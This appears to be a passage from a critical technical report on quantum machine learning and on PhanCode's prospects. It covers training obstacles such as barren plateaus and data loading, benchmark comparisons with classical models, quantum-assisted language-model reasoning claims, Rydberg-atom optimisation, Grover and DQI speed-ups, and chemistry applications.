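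2. Apply the adjustable gate. This rotates the qubit by a further angle θ, which also starts at 30 degrees.
3. Measure. The rotations add up to 60 degrees, so the result is 0 with probability cos²(30°), or 75%. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the average over many shots is 0.5, which is cos(60°).
4. Compute the loss, a number for how wrong the output is. If the correct label is +1, the squared error is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25.
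5. Estimate the gradient, the slope of the loss as θ changes. The processor runs the circuit again with θ shifted up and down by 90 degrees, and the averages are −0.87 and 0.87. Half the difference, −0.87, is the slope of the output. The slope of the loss is then 2 × (0.5 − 1) × (−0.87) = 0.87.

The slope is positive, so the classical computer lowers θ. A reduction of 5 degrees raises the output to 0.57 and cuts the loss to 0.18. The computer repeats the loop until the loss stops falling. This "parameter-shift rule" gives the exact slope for many common gates even though the shifts are large, apart from the statistical error caused by a limited number of shots.

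In *Matched but Not Better*, Siraj, Habib and Ruban (2026) trained a more typical circuit to make medical predictions. The circuit loaded each patient's data as rotations of four qubits, then applied layers of adjustable rotations and entangling gates. An ordinary linear formula turned the four measured averages into a prediction.

The parameter-shift rule requires two extra circuits for every parameter. With 100 parameters, 1,000 training examples and 1,000 shots per circuit, one training step takes 200 million runs, or more than five hours at 10,000 runs a second. In a classical neural network, a single backward pass computes the slopes for all the parameters in about the time it takes to run the network a few times. Yao.jl can do something similar for a simulated circuit, but on a real processor a program can't read the intermediate states without destroying them.

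### Paddle Quantum

Wang Xin led development of Paddle Quantum, the Baidu toolkit that Yao worked on. It runs on PaddlePaddle, Baidu's software for training neural networks. In a 2021 talk at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, Wang presented Paddle Quantum as part of a plan to use quantum computing to advance AI and to use AI to remove bottlenecks in quantum research. PhanCode is now pursuing much the same plan.

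Public development of Paddle Quantum stopped more than three years ago. According to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, Baidu's team created the code repository in May 2020 and last updated it in April 2023, around the time of version 2.4.0. Seven contributors made 76 updates. Nine months after the last update, Baidu said it would leave quantum research, as Physics World's *Baidu and Alibaba plan to quit quantum computing research* (2024) reported. People still downloaded the package 354 times in one month of early 2026, and its open licence would allow PhanCode to reuse the code. The project shows that Wang and Yao can build tools for training quantum models, but the evidence on whether such models are worth training has become less favourable since 2020.

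### Loading the data

A quantum processor can store many numbers in a few qubits by encoding each number as an amplitude. A greyscale image of about a million pixels fits into the amplitudes of 20 qubits. But loading n numbers this way generally takes on the order of n gates, as Siraj and colleagues point out, so this image needs about a million. Measurement destroys the state, so the processor must reload the image for every run. Even if the quantum algorithm itself took only a few hundred gates, the loading would cancel the speed-up, since a classical program could read every pixel in about a million steps.

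Another method uses one rotation per number, as in the one-qubit example. It is quick, but in its basic form it needs a qubit for each number, so researchers first compress the data classically. For one cancer dataset, Siraj and colleagues reduced 200 gene measurements to four combined values before using the quantum circuit, so the classical step determined which information was kept.

*Concentration of Data Encoding in Parameterized Quantum Circuits* (2022) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, deeper loading circuits can also bring the average encoded state close to a completely random one, in which every measurement result is equally likely. The rest of the circuit then receives almost the same input for examples from different categories.

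One proposed solution to the loading problem is a quantum memory that could supply every entry of a stored dataset in superposition. However, *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) argues that the classical equipment needed to run such a memory could often do the computation by itself. The team, which includes researchers from Google and Caltech, proposes a different solution. Loading is also less of a problem if the data is quantum to begin with, for example when it comes from quantum sensors. *Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have both proved and demonstrated exponential advantages for such data. But PhanCode's target customers in finance and medicine mostly have ordinary records.

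### Barren plateaus

Training depends on the gradient, which in many variational circuits shrinks almost to zero as the circuit gets larger. *Structure makes quantum circuits trainable* (Xie, Szpankowski and Grama, 2026) says a barren plateau occurs when the gradient averages zero over random parameter settings and its variance shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits. The loss surface is then nearly flat, and the optimiser can't find a direction that lowers the loss.

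Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023), in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?*, explain this geometrically. The loss measures the overlap between two vectors, one representing the input state and the other representing the circuit together with its final measurement. For n qubits, these vectors have 4^n dimensions, or about 10^30 for 50 qubits. Two random vectors in such a large space are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the overlap is close to zero for almost any settings the optimiser tries.

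Suppose a 50-qubit circuit has a gradient variance of 2^-50. A typical gradient is the square root of that, 2^-25, or about 0.00000003. The statistical error after N runs is roughly 1/√N, so the processor needs about 2^50 runs, or 10^15, before the gradient stands out from the noise. If the variance is 2^-n for n qubits, the time for a single parameter at 10,000 runs a second is:

| Qubits | Runs needed | Time |
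|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 million | Under 2 minutes |
| 30 | 1 billion | 30 hours |
| 40 | 1 trillion | 3.5 years |
| 50 | 10^15 | 3,600 years |
| 60 | 10^18 | 3.7 million years |

Better hardware wouldn't remove the problem, because the calculation already assumes perfect gates. Noise can also create plateaus. The table shows why a model can train well in a 20-qubit test but be practically impossible to train at the size where it might beat a classical computer.

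The usual reply is that only some circuits have barren plateaus, so designers should choose others. PhanCode's Zhu Chenghong and Wang Xin co-wrote a paper on the problem, *Statistical Analysis of Quantum State Learning Process in Quantum Neural Networks* (Zhang et al., 2023), which lists several remedies from earlier research. One is to choose starting parameters that make the circuit do almost nothing, so that it begins with less randomness. Another is to train the circuit one layer at a time, though the paper cites counterexamples in which the added layers made no effective progress.

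A circuit can also have the same symmetry as its task. In *Defeating Barren Plateaus with Task-Aligned Symmetry*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) studied quantum networks that read a sequence one step at a time. The variance of the gradient shrank exponentially with the length of the sequence when each step had its own parameters, but only polynomially when all the steps shared the same parameters.

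Xie and colleagues' method checks a circuit before training by running it at random settings and estimating the variance of the gradient directly. The number of runs grows polynomially as the smallest variance of interest shrinks, so the method can detect a useful gradient in a reasonable number of runs. PhanCode could sensibly include such a test in its resource estimates, since a customer would want to know about a plateau before paying for months of processor time.

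### Circuits that train well are often easy to simulate

Cerezo and colleagues noticed that the usual ways to avoid a barren plateau all confine the important part of the calculation to a small part of the full space, where an ordinary computer can often do the work too. In one of Xie's examples, the gates rotate all the qubits together, and the state never leaves a space of at most n + 1 dimensions. For 50 qubits, a laptop therefore needs to track only 51 numbers instead of 2^50.

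For some circuits, a quantum processor still has to collect data at the start. After that, a classical computer can calculate the loss for any parameters and do all the training. A customer would then need the quantum processor for one batch of measurements rather than a training loop that lasts weeks.

Cerezo and colleagues checked their argument case by case for widely used circuit designs but did not prove it for every possible circuit. They acknowledge that a good starting point might lead the optimiser to a useful region even if most of the surface is flat. A classical simulation that is efficient in theory can also be too slow in practice, so a quantum processor could still be worth using. For instance, if the simulation's running time grows as n^10, where n is the number of qubits, a 100-qubit circuit takes 10^20 steps.

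Xie and colleagues agree that a circuit without a plateau isn't necessarily easy to simulate, although ordinary computers can simulate all of their own plateau-free examples. *Research progress on quantum neural networks and quantum machine learning*, a 2026 review, describes the known plateau-free circuits that are hard to simulate as artificial and of no practical use in machine learning. Some of them, for example, imitate Shor's algorithm for factoring numbers. To sell variational circuits to industry, a company would need a model that is trainable, hard to simulate and useful, and it is difficult to achieve all three at once.

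### Comparisons with classical models

Most tests of quantum learning models use small circuits simulated on ordinary computers. *Better than classical?* (Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld, 2024), from the Canadian quantum computing company Xanadu, compared 12 quantum models with standard classical ones on 160 datasets, using up to 18 qubits. The classical models did better overall. The quantum models often performed as well or better without their entangling gates, so entanglement probably contributed little.

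Published papers had given a very different impression. Bowles and colleagues looked at 55 papers that mentioned both "quantum machine learning" and "outperform". About 40% claimed that a quantum model beat a classical one, and 4% found that it didn't. The search term favours positive papers, and selective publication could also produce similar results even if every researcher were honest. The team imagined 100 researchers who each try 20 quantum models and publish only the best. If quantum models score 0.55 on average and classical ones 0.65, the published quantum models would average 0.74.

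In November 2026, Siraj and colleagues ran a stricter test on six medical datasets. They gave every model the same four inputs and the same 25 splits of patients into training and test sets, and tuned the classical models as well as the quantum ones. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

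No quantum model was significantly better than any classical one. The variational circuit scored 0.007 lower on average than the best classical model for each dataset. The team also tested a quantum kernel, which measures how similar two patients are by comparing their encoded quantum states. It scored 0.006 lower than its closest classical counterpart, which is close enough to count as a tie, but on a diabetes survey it scored 0.076 lower than the best classical model. A version without entanglement, which is easy for a classical computer to simulate, did as well as the full quantum kernel.

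Those figures are based on exact kernel values. When the team simulated noisy gates and estimated each value from 1,024 shots, the AUROC fell by 0.054, mostly because of the limited number of shots. A group of 2,000 patients has about two million pairs, so a processor doing 10,000 shots a second would need about 57 hours to compare them all. A laptop can calculate the classical kernel in a fraction of a second.

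The study also shows that a tuning mistake can easily change the conclusion. When the scale that turns data into rotation angles was not tuned, the quantum kernel scored between 0.48 and 0.59. A researcher who skipped this tuning could have concluded that quantum kernels were useless, while one who tuned only the quantum model could have reported an advantage.

Other recent results are similar, with some exceptions. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum vs. Classical Machine Learning: A Unified Empirical Comparison*, compared seven pairs of models and found that the quantum versions were no better in overall prediction, stability or training time, though they saw promise in filtering noise and reducing false alarms. In *How Quantum Is the Advantage?* (2026), which covers four datasets of attacks on computer networks, classical models matched or beat quantum ones in overall detection,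 but a four-qubit hybrid caught more attacks on one dataset when false alarms were limited to 1% of harmless traffic. That limit is realistic for a security team, so the result deserves a test on real hardware. *Quantum vs. Classical Machine Learning: A Benchmark Study for Financial Prediction* (2026) also found quantum gains in some tasks and a classical lead in others.

The clearest contrary result is *Do We Really Need Quantum Machine Learning?* (2026), which reports that quantum models recognised handwritten digits more accurately than classical ones and that their lead grew with more data. The images came from MNIST, a standard dataset that Bowles and colleagues had warned about. Researchers usually have to shrink MNIST images or compress them classically to fit them into a small quantum model. When the images are shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels, 70% of the test images also appear in the training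 set. Many studies also test models on only two digits, and a simple linear classifier can tell 0 from 1 almost perfectly. The result would be more convincing if the quantum model also beat the best classical score on the full-size images, on which ordinary networks have long had error rates of about 0.6%.

Supporters of quantum machine learning can reasonably argue that small tests are a poor guide to how large machines will perform. Huang and colleagues compare the field to the early years of neural networks, when nobody had enough computing power to see what the networks could do. But a circuit that researchers can simulate can't demonstrate a speed-up, because an ordinary computer can do the same calculation. Evidence of an advantage has to come from mathematical proof or from quantum processors that ordinary computers can't simulate.

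### Generating samples that classical computers can't

Huang and colleagues, who are mostly at Google, used both kinds of evidence. Their models learn the probability of every output string of bits for each input string, then generate new outputs. The models are designed so that the outputs are easy to analyse classically for some inputs but not for others, especially the all-zeros string. An ordinary computer can work out the circuit's parameters from training data that includes a mixture of inputs. A quantum processor is needed only to generate new outputs for the hard inputs.

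For large enough circuits, the team proved that no efficient classical algorithm can generate these outputs accurately, given standard assumptions in complexity theory. This partly answers the objection from Cerezo and colleagues, because the circuits are easy to train but their outputs are hard to reproduce classically. The training happens on a classical computer, which is consistent with part of their argument.

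In the experiment, the researchers chose parameters, generated training data from them and recovered each parameter to within about 0.001. They then ran the trained circuits on a superconducting processor with up to 68 qubits. As the circuits grew, its samples became much better than those from transformers and decision trees trained on the same data. The comparison favoured the quantum model because it had the same structure as the process that produced the data. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a classical simulator designed to exploit this structure might still have kept up at some of the sizes they tested.

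For sizes too large for classical computers to handle, they relied on inference. They used a mathematical mapping to treat an earlier random-sampling experiment on 67 qubits as one of their own trained models. They calculated that about a million training samples would be enough to learn its parameters, and that the quantum samples would be better than anything the Frontier supercomputer could produce in 18,000 years.

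The proof and the experiment are strong evidence that quantum generative models can do something classical ones can't. But the data is artificial, and the team says it still has to look for practical data with suitable patterns. A bank with transaction records or a hospital with scans has no reason yet to expect a benefit.

### Learning from more data than a computer can store

Zhao and colleagues worked on a problem closer to ordinary machine learning. In their approach, the processor receives one random example at a time, makes a small change to its qubits and discards the example, so it does not need to load the whole dataset at once.

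Suppose a dataset has 1,000 items, each with a yes-or-no label. Ten qubits have enough amplitudes for one per item. The processor reads 100,000 random examples, so each item comes up about 100 times. Each time a "yes" item appears, a gate shifts the phase of its amplitude by 1.8 degrees. After about 100 appearances, the shifts add up to 180 degrees, which flips the amplitude's sign. The amplitudes of "no" items don't change. The qubits now encode the labels in a form that a quantum algorithm can use, although no memory ever held the full list.

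The flips aren't perfect, because some items will come up 90 times and others 110. Ten times as many examples would cut the error to about a tenth. An algorithm that uses the pattern Q times needs Q² times as many examples, and the researchers proved that no method of this kind can do better. For the output, they extract a small classical model from repeated measurements, and an ordinary computer can then use it to make predictions.

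They proved that a quantum computer can classify data, reduce it to its main patterns and solve systems of linear equations using a number of qubits that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. A classical computer that processes the same stream of examples needs almost as much memory as the full problem. The proof doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about which problems are hard. If the data keeps changing, a classical computer with too little memory also needs vastly more examples.

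The researchers compared the methods on real data, including film reviews and the gene activity of individual blood cells. They estimated that fewer than 60 logical qubits could match classical methods that used 10,000 to a million times as much memory. These figures come from classical calculations that used the algorithm's mathematical guarantees to predict its final accuracy. The researchers did not run the tests on a quantum processor. The classical methods were general-purpose, so a classical program written for a particular dataset might do better.

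The quantum computer's advantage is in memory, which is cheap for classical computers. Even a classical computer that needed a million numbers for each of 60 logical qubits would store only 60 million numbers, which fit into half a gigabyte. In the surface-code example with a physical error rate of 0.1%, 60 logical qubits would take more than 50,000 physical qubits. The quantum processor also has to read at least as many examples as a classical computer would. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a classical computer with enough memory takes a comparable time and may be faster, since its gates are faster.

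The method could therefore be valuable where nobody can store the data, as in some large scientific experiments. The lower limits on classical memory come from specially constructed problems, but the quantum algorithm works on any dataset that meets certain conditions, such as a feature table of mostly zeros. This is therefore the strongest result so far for quantum learning from ordinary data, though the algorithm needs a fault-tolerant machine that nobody has built.

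### Claims about language-model reasoning

A few groups are trying to connect quantum hardware to language models directly. Kong (2025) wrote in *Hybrid Quantum Transformer for Language Generation* that no earlier hybrid of quantum and classical computing had generated coherent text, and presented a model intended to do so. Zhao Junhua, a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and chief scientist of the start-up QuantumMind, described his team's system, QART, to the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech in *港中深教授创业做量子AI，用量子计算增强大模型推理* (2026).

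QART leaves the language model's parameters unchanged. It uses information from the model's internal layers and text to turn the choice between possible reasoning steps into an optimisation problem. For example, suppose there are three possible steps, A, B and C. Including A adds −2 to the total, and including B or C adds −1 each. A and B contradict each other, so including both adds a penalty of 3. Choosing A and C gives the lowest total, −3. QART sends larger problems of this type to a photonic device made by QBoson (玻色量子), then passes the solution back to the model.

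The device is specialised for combinatorial optimisation and is not a general quantum computer that runs circuits of gates. It solved the test problems in tens of milliseconds. As Zhao Junhua points out, that does not include the time the language model takes to run, or the time needed to translate its reasoning into an optimisation problem and back.

QuantumMind's scores appear in *从量子计算到量子 AI* (2026), a promotional article on the Chinese financial website CNFOL (中金在线). The company tested three language models on six benchmarks and reports that QART improved scores in 14 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark. DeepSeek V4 Flash's score on a science programming test rose from 17.18% to 31.62%. GLM-5.3's score on a test of computer tasks rose from 14.29% to 20.63%, and GPT-5.5's score on a software engineering test rose from 67% to 72.5%. The GLM scores are consistent with 9 and 13 successes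 in 63 tasks, so that improvement may come from only four tasks.

These scores come from comparing a model with QART to the same model without it, so they can't show what the quantum device contributed. Language models often do better when they get extra time to search for an answer and check it. A fair test would replace the photonic device with an ordinary optimisation program on a laptop and leave the rest of QART unchanged. If the scores stayed the same, the benefit would come from rewriting the reasoning as an optimisation problem. Zhao Junhua told DeepTech that quantum hardware doesn't automatically bring an advantage and that his team still has to compare it with advanced classical algorithms.

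*Practical Quantum CIM Empowerment via All-Domestic-Core Agentic Large Model* (2026) makes a related claim for a coherent Ising machine, an optical device in which light pulses settle into a pattern that represents a good solution. A language model translates a request into a problem for the machine, and feedback from the machine's repeated attempts is meant to improve the model's reasoning. A classical solver can also provide this kind of feedback, so the claim needs the same comparison. This would also apply to PhanCode if it sold "AI model optimisation" of this kind.

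### Energy and the cost of large models

The advantages described above are in memory or in generating certain samples, and neither directly lowers energy use, although supporters sometimes suggest that quantum computers could reduce the electricity that AI uses. A machine that draws less power than a data centre can still use more energy if it takes much longer. If a quantum computer and its cooling system drew 25 kilowatts, the 57-hour comparison of 2,000 patients would use about 1,400 kilowatt-hours, while a laptop would use less than one watt-hour for the classical version.

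Large language models are an especially poor fit for current quantum methods. They mostly multiply large tables of numbers, which graphics processors do very well. Loading 100 billion parameters as amplitudes would take about 100 billion gates. Even without error correction, running those gates one after another at 100 nanoseconds each would take nearly three hours for a single run of the circuit. A group of modern AI chips can read the same parameters from memory in under a second.

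The Google and Caltech results don't change this. Huang and colleagues' generative model trains on classical computers but needs quantum hardware to run, so each output would cost more. Zhao and colleagues' memory savings apply to simpler methods than transformers, and companies that train language models already store their data.

QART adds a photonic device to the graphics processors that run the language model, and Zhao Junhua considers replacing those processors unrealistic at this stage. QART could still save energy if better choices early in a task prevented many failed attempts. To test this, QuantumMind would have to measure the electricity used per correctly completed task, including the photonic device and every retry, and compare it with the figure for the same system running an ordinary solver.

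## Finance, logistics, medicine and materials as uses

According to Lighthouse, PhanCode is testing financial optimisation and biomedicine with unnamed customers. It also lists logistics and materials simulation among the uses of its algorithms. Banks and delivery firms mostly need to choose the best of many arrangements. Their data is ordinary numbers, and classical software handles such choices very well. Chemists and materials scientists need to know how electrons behave, and electrons follow the same quantum rules as a quantum computer's qubits. Biomedicine includes both kinds of work, since a drug company might want to simulate a molecule or choose which of many candidates to test.

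### From a portfolio to a quantum circuit

Suppose an investor must buy exactly two of four shares: a bank, an insurer, a wind farm and a grocer. The variables b, i, w and g are 1 if the investor buys that share and 0 if not. The expected returns are 8, 6, 5 and 4. The bank and the insurer tend to fall together, so holding both adds a risk cost of 6. Holding the bank and the wind farm adds 2. The investor wants the lowest value of this cost function:

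C = −8b − 6i − 5w − 4g + 6bi + 2bw + 20(b + i + w + g − 2)²

The last term is zero when exactly two shares are chosen and at least 20 otherwise, which enforces the two-share rule. The bank and the insurer have the highest returns, but choosing them gives an objective value of −8. Choosing the bank and the grocer gives −12, the lowest of all 16 combinations.

A delivery route needs more variables. One common method uses a yes-or-no variable for each pairing of a stop with a place in the order, such as "the pharmacy is the third stop". Ten stops then need 100 variables, which have about 10^30 possible settings, although only 3.6 million of these describe a valid route. A laptop can check all 3.6 million in well under a second.

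QAOA, the algorithm from the radio-station example, searches for good choices by making the amplitudes of bad ones cancel. This works perfectly in a very small case, where an investor must hold exactly one of two equally good shares. The circuit starts with an amplitude of 1/2 for each of 00, 01, 10 and 11. The scoring gates multiply the amplitudes of the valid choices, 01 and 10, by −i. The mixer then rotates each qubit by 45 degrees, which blends the four amplitudes. The new amplitude of 00 is (cos 45° − sin 45°)/2, which is zero, and so is that of 11. Only the valid choices are left, each with a probability of 50%.

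In larger problems, one pair of angles can't cancel every bad choice, so the circuit repeats the scoring gates and the mixer in layers. With p layers, a classical computer has to tune 2p angles, which brings the same training problems as other variational circuits. QAOA can in theory find the best answer with enough layers, but each layer adds noise. In a real portfolio of 100 assets, nearly every pair shares some risk, so one layer needs gates for 4,950 pairs, or 9,900 CNOTs. At the 99.921% fidelity reported for Helios, that layer would run without an error about once in 2,500 attempts. This estimate assumes one qubit per asset, which only allows the investor to buy a fixed amount of each asset or none.

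### Choosing unconnected points with atoms

Neutral-atom machines can solve one kind of optimisation problem without gates. The problem, known as maximum independent set, is to find the largest set of points in a graph with no line joining any two of them. If the points are radio masts and the lines join masts that interfere, the answer is the largest group that can use the same channel. If the points are shares and the lines join those that tend to fall together, the answer is the largest group in which no two shares tend to fall together.

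Hannes Pichler and colleagues proposed the method in *Quantum Optimization for Maximum Independent Set Using Rydberg Atom Arrays* (2018). The machine places one atom at each point. A laser can excite an atom to a Rydberg state, in which its outer electron is far from the nucleus and the atom strongly affects its neighbours. The laser can't easily excite both atoms in a pair if they are within a certain distance of each other, called the blockade radius, so the excited atoms tend to form a set of unconnected points.

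The cost function is minus the number of excited atoms, plus a penalty V, greater than 1, for every connected pair in which both atoms are excited. With three atoms in a row, exciting the two ends gives −2, while exciting only the middle one gives −1. Exciting two neighbours gives −2 + V, which is worse than −1. The laser starts at a frequency at which excited atoms have a higher energy than unexcited ones, and the frequency slowly changes until they have a lower one. If the change is slow enough, the atoms stay in their lowest-energy state and end up in the best arrangement.

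PhanCode's Liu Jinguo, then at Harvard and QuEra, co-authored the best-known test. *Quantum Optimization of Maximum Independent Set using Rydberg Atom Arrays* (Ebadi, Keesling and colleagues, 2022) used up to 289 atoms. The team first tried a version of QAOA made of laser pulses. On a graph of 179 points, adding pulses improved the results only up to four pulses. A smooth sweep of the laser frequency did better, so the team used that for the rest of the study.

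The team compared the sweep with simulated annealing, a classical method that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting bad ones, on 36 especially hard graphs of up to 80 points. These graphs have many sets one point short of the best, where a search can get stuck. If this measure of hardness rises a hundredfold, simulated annealing takes about 115 times as long and the quantum machine about 80 times as long, according to the team's fitted formulas. This difference is within the margin of error. For the graphs on which the sweep was slow enough to follow the lowest-energy state, the quantum figure falls to about 18. This is the "superlinear quantum speedup" in the paper's abstract. A customer couldn't easily tell in advance which graphs would benefit, because the team identified them with a separate classical calculation.

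Andrist, Schuetz and colleagues (2023), from Amazon and JPMorgan Chase, tested stronger classical methods in *Hardness of the Maximum Independent Set Problem on Unit-Disk Graphs*. They rewrote simulated annealing so that it considered only valid sets, could swap neighbouring points and restarted often. With these changes, a hundredfold rise in hardness made it about 21 times slower, nearly the same as the best quantum figure.

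They also solved such graphs exactly, with up to thousands of points, within minutes on ordinary hardware. One of their programs moves an imaginary line across the graph and stores only the best result for each arrangement of points along that line. Ignoring constant factors, this takes about a million steps for 289 points, although there are 2^289 possible sets. Andrist and colleagues found that longer-range or random connections make the problem much harder for classical solvers, so graphs with these connections are better places to look for a quantum advantage.

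### Liu's later work

Liu has since become a critic of the 2022 result. *Encoding computationally hard problems in triangular Rydberg atom arrays* (Pan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a paper from his group, calls the speed-up "not completely convincing", partly because an ordinary computer had repaired the machine's answer from each run by removing points that broke the rule and then adding any others that would fit. *Encoding Maximum Independent Set on Triangular Rydberg Atom Arrays with Uniform Detuning* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for the 179-point graph, more than 90% of the raw outputs broke the rule and only about 0.03% were best possible sets. Even after the repairs, the success rate was below 1%.

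Liu's group proposes arranging the atoms in triangles instead of squares. The force between excited atoms falls with the sixth power of distance. The weakest needed interaction is only 8 times as strong as the strongest unwanted one in the square layout, compared with 27 times in the triangular layout. The team tested this in simulation on six points in two groups of three, with every point joined to all three in the other group. In the triangular layout, slower sweeps led to fewer broken rules and more correct answers. The square layout didn't show this improvement, even with repairs.

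A triangular layout can represent any graph, but it needs many more atoms than the graph has points. Chains of atoms carry each point's value across the array, and small clusters of atoms let the chains cross. One 10-point graph took 346 atoms with one method and 510 with another, although a laptop could check all 1,024 subsets of its points. The general method needs at most 21.5n² atoms for a graph of n points, so an array of 6,100 atoms, among the largest built, is guaranteed to fit only graphs of up to 16 points, though larger sparse graphs can fit too. Liu's design is an improvement, but the machine would have to be vastly larger to handle a graph that is hard for a classical computer.

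The 2026 paper also lists Liu at "QudeLeap Research" in Shanghai. The name resembles "Code Leap", one machine translation of PhanCode's Chinese name, but no public source confirms a connection. If the two are connected, the paper may be the first published research from PhanCode's own staff.

An independent test in November 2026 shows that current atom machines still need much improvement. In *Benchmarking Two Analog Quantum Computer Modalities with Quantum Annealing*, Pelofske (2026) ran nine graphs of 128 to 243 points on QuEra's atom machine, Aquila, and on superconducting machines from the Canadian company D-Wave. The graphs suited Aquila's layout, and Pelofske did not correct the machines' answers. D-Wave's newest machine found a largest valid set for all nine graphs, while Aquila did so for none. On the largest graph, Aquila's best valid set had 55 points, and the true maximum was 64.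 Only 104 of Aquila's 40,000 runs on that graph gave a valid set from correctly placed atoms.

Pelofske used standard settings for Aquila, so careful tuning might have improved its results. D-Wave's success doesn't show an advantage over classical computers, since the correct answers came from GenericTensorNetworks.jl, a classical program that Liu helped to write.

### Quadratic speed-ups

Quantum computers have a proven advantage in searching an unstructured list. Grover's algorithm finds one item among N in about √N steps, while a classical search needs about N/2 on average. With four items, each starts with an amplitude of 1/2. One gate changes the sign of the correct item's amplitude to −1/2, which makes the average 1/4. The next operation reflects every amplitude around this average, so the three wrong ones become 0 and the correct one becomes 1 after a single step. Longer lists need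 more steps because each step adds only a little to the correct amplitude.

In the talk reported by Huxiu, Jin gave the example of 100 million items, which take about 50 million steps on average classically and about 10,000 with Grover's algorithm. This sounds decisive, but the steps take very different amounts of time. Suppose one classical processor core checks 10^9 options a second, and a fault-tolerant quantum computer makes 1,000 search steps a second. If the classical core has to check all N options, the two take equally long when

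N/10^9 = √N/1,000

The solution is N = 10^12, and both take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The quantum computer is faster only on longer searches. If a company rents a million cores, the break-even point rises to 10^24 options, and the search takes about 32 years. Adding quantum processors helps less, because a million of them working in parallel would finish only 1,000 times sooner than one.

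A thousand steps a second is also optimistic, because at each step the machine has to calculate the cost function for the options in superposition. In the earlier resource estimate, each T gate in sequence took 23 microseconds, so only about 43 fit in a millisecond. If the cost function needs 10,000 T gates in sequence, the break-even time against a single core rises from 17 minutes to about 20 months.

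Good classical programs also avoid checking every option. For the 289-point graphs, Grover's algorithm would need about 3 × 10^43 steps, compared with about a million for the program from Amazon and JPMorgan. The physicist Li Xiaopeng makes a misleading comparison in Fudan University's *Crafting the Keys to Unlock the Quantum Frontier* (2026), saying that a classical computer would have to try all 2^1,000 possible paths through a maze with 1,000 junctions one by one. A standard program marks each junction it reaches and never explores it twice, so it needs only a few thousand steps.

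Quantum versions of some cleverer classical methods, including simulated annealing, may also give a quadratic speed-up, but they would have the same problem with slow steps. *Quadratic Quantum Speedup for Finding Independent Set of a Graph* (2025) proves such a speed-up only for finding two unconnected points in a graph. A graph with 1,000 points has 499,500 pairs, which the classical core in the example could check in half a millisecond.

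### Decoded quantum interferometry

A quantum optimiser probably needs more than a quadratic speed-up to be useful in business. The leading recent proposal is decoded quantum interferometry (DQI), which Jordan and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. It turns the search for a good answer into the task of correcting errors in a coded message. The algorithm prepares a superposition of possible error patterns, uses a decoder to identify them, and applies a Fourier transform that makes the amplitudes of good answers add up.

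DQI works best on a problem called optimal polynomial intersection. At each of many positions, a list gives the allowed values, and the aim is to find a polynomial that takes an allowed value at as many positions as possible. Suppose there are 100 positions, half of all values are allowed at each, and the polynomial has 50 free coefficients. A standard classical method chooses the coefficients to satisfy 50 positions exactly. The other 50 are a matter of luck, and half of them will probably work, so the total is 75. *Quantum Approximation Complexity of Classical Optimization Problems* (2026) gives the share that DQI reaches as

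(1 + √(R(2 − R)))/2

where R is the number of coefficients divided by the number of positions. Here R is 0.5, so DQI satisfies about 93.

Wu and Yang (2026), in *Exponential quantum advantages for decoded quantum interferometry in the streaming setting*, proved that decoded quantum interferometry can save a great deal of memory. Their version reads the data once and reaches 93% with very little memory, while any classical program needs far more memory to reach even 76%, however long it runs. This advantage matters less if the classical computer has enough memory, as with the learning algorithm from Google and Caltech. *A provable quantum advantage for approximate optimization via decoded quantum interferometry* (2026) proves an advantage in speed, but only where the algorithm gets its data by querying a black box. That condition doesn't hold for a customer's data, which is in a file that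 a classical program can read and analyse.

For such ordinary data, no proof rules out a better classical method. *On the Complexity of Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (2025) shows that one known way of simulating quantum algorithms fails on DQI, but other simulation methods may work. Wu and Yang note that known classical algorithms can already pass 75% in quasi-polynomial time in their example, though these algorithms need exponential time in other cases. *No Exponential Quantum Advantage for Decoded Quantum Interferometry with Local Quantum Decoders* (2026) rules out an exponential advantage for one class of decoders. Bu, Gu and colleagues also found in *Decoded Quantum Interferometry Under Noise* (2025) that noise can reduce the quality of the answers exponentially, depending on the structure of the problem.

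PhanCode's customers would also need problems with a structure the decoder can use. Polynomials have a suitable algebraic pattern, but portfolios and delivery routes generally don't. Other researchers tried DQI on MaxCut, the problem in the radio-station example, and ruled out a quantum advantage in the cases they analysed.

### Molecules and materials

The case for quantum computers is stronger in chemistry. Each orbital in a molecule can hold two electrons of opposite spin. With 50 orbitals and 25 electrons of each spin, there are about 1.6 × 10^28 possible arrangements, and an exact classical calculation has to track an amplitude for each one. A quantum computer can represent them all with 100 qubits, one for each combination of orbital and spin.

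The input is also small, at most a few million numbers here. An ordinary computer calculates these numbers, which describe how strongly the electrons interact, and the compiler builds them into the circuit. The quantum computer then prepares an approximate state of the molecule and simulates how it changes over time. A state with energy E picks up a phase in proportion to E, and phase estimation measures that phase. The customer gets one useful number, the energy, instead of a long list of amplitudes. The number of gates grows as a modest power of the number of orbitals, while the work required for exact classical calculations grows exponentially.

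This advantage depends partly on a good starting state. If the starting state has a 1% overlap with the lowest-energy state, about one run in 100 gives the right energy. Good starting states are hardest to find for the most complicated molecules. Finding the lowest energy is thought to be hard in the worst case, even for quantum computers. Chemists also have very good approximate methods for ordinary computers. The best targets are molecules in which many electrons strongly influence one another, because those approximate methods are least reliable there.

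The standard example is FeMoco, a cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulphur atoms in an enzyme that bacteria use to make ammonia. Industry makes ammonia at high temperature and pressure, and Jin estimates that this uses 2% of the world's energy. Joonho Lee and colleagues calculated in 2021 that computing one energy of FeMoco would take about four million physical qubits and just under four days. They assumed physical error rates of 0.1% and a one-microsecond cycle, as in the earlier resource estimates. Newer algorithms and error-correcting codes have since lowered the requirements, but FeMoco remains far beyond machines with around 100 qubits.

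To design a better catalyst, chemists need to compare the energies of many stages of a reaction. Calculating 50 energies at four days each would take more than six months on one machine. The energies also have to be accurate, because at room temperature an error of one kilocalorie per mole in the energy barrier changes the predicted speed of a reaction by a factor of about five.

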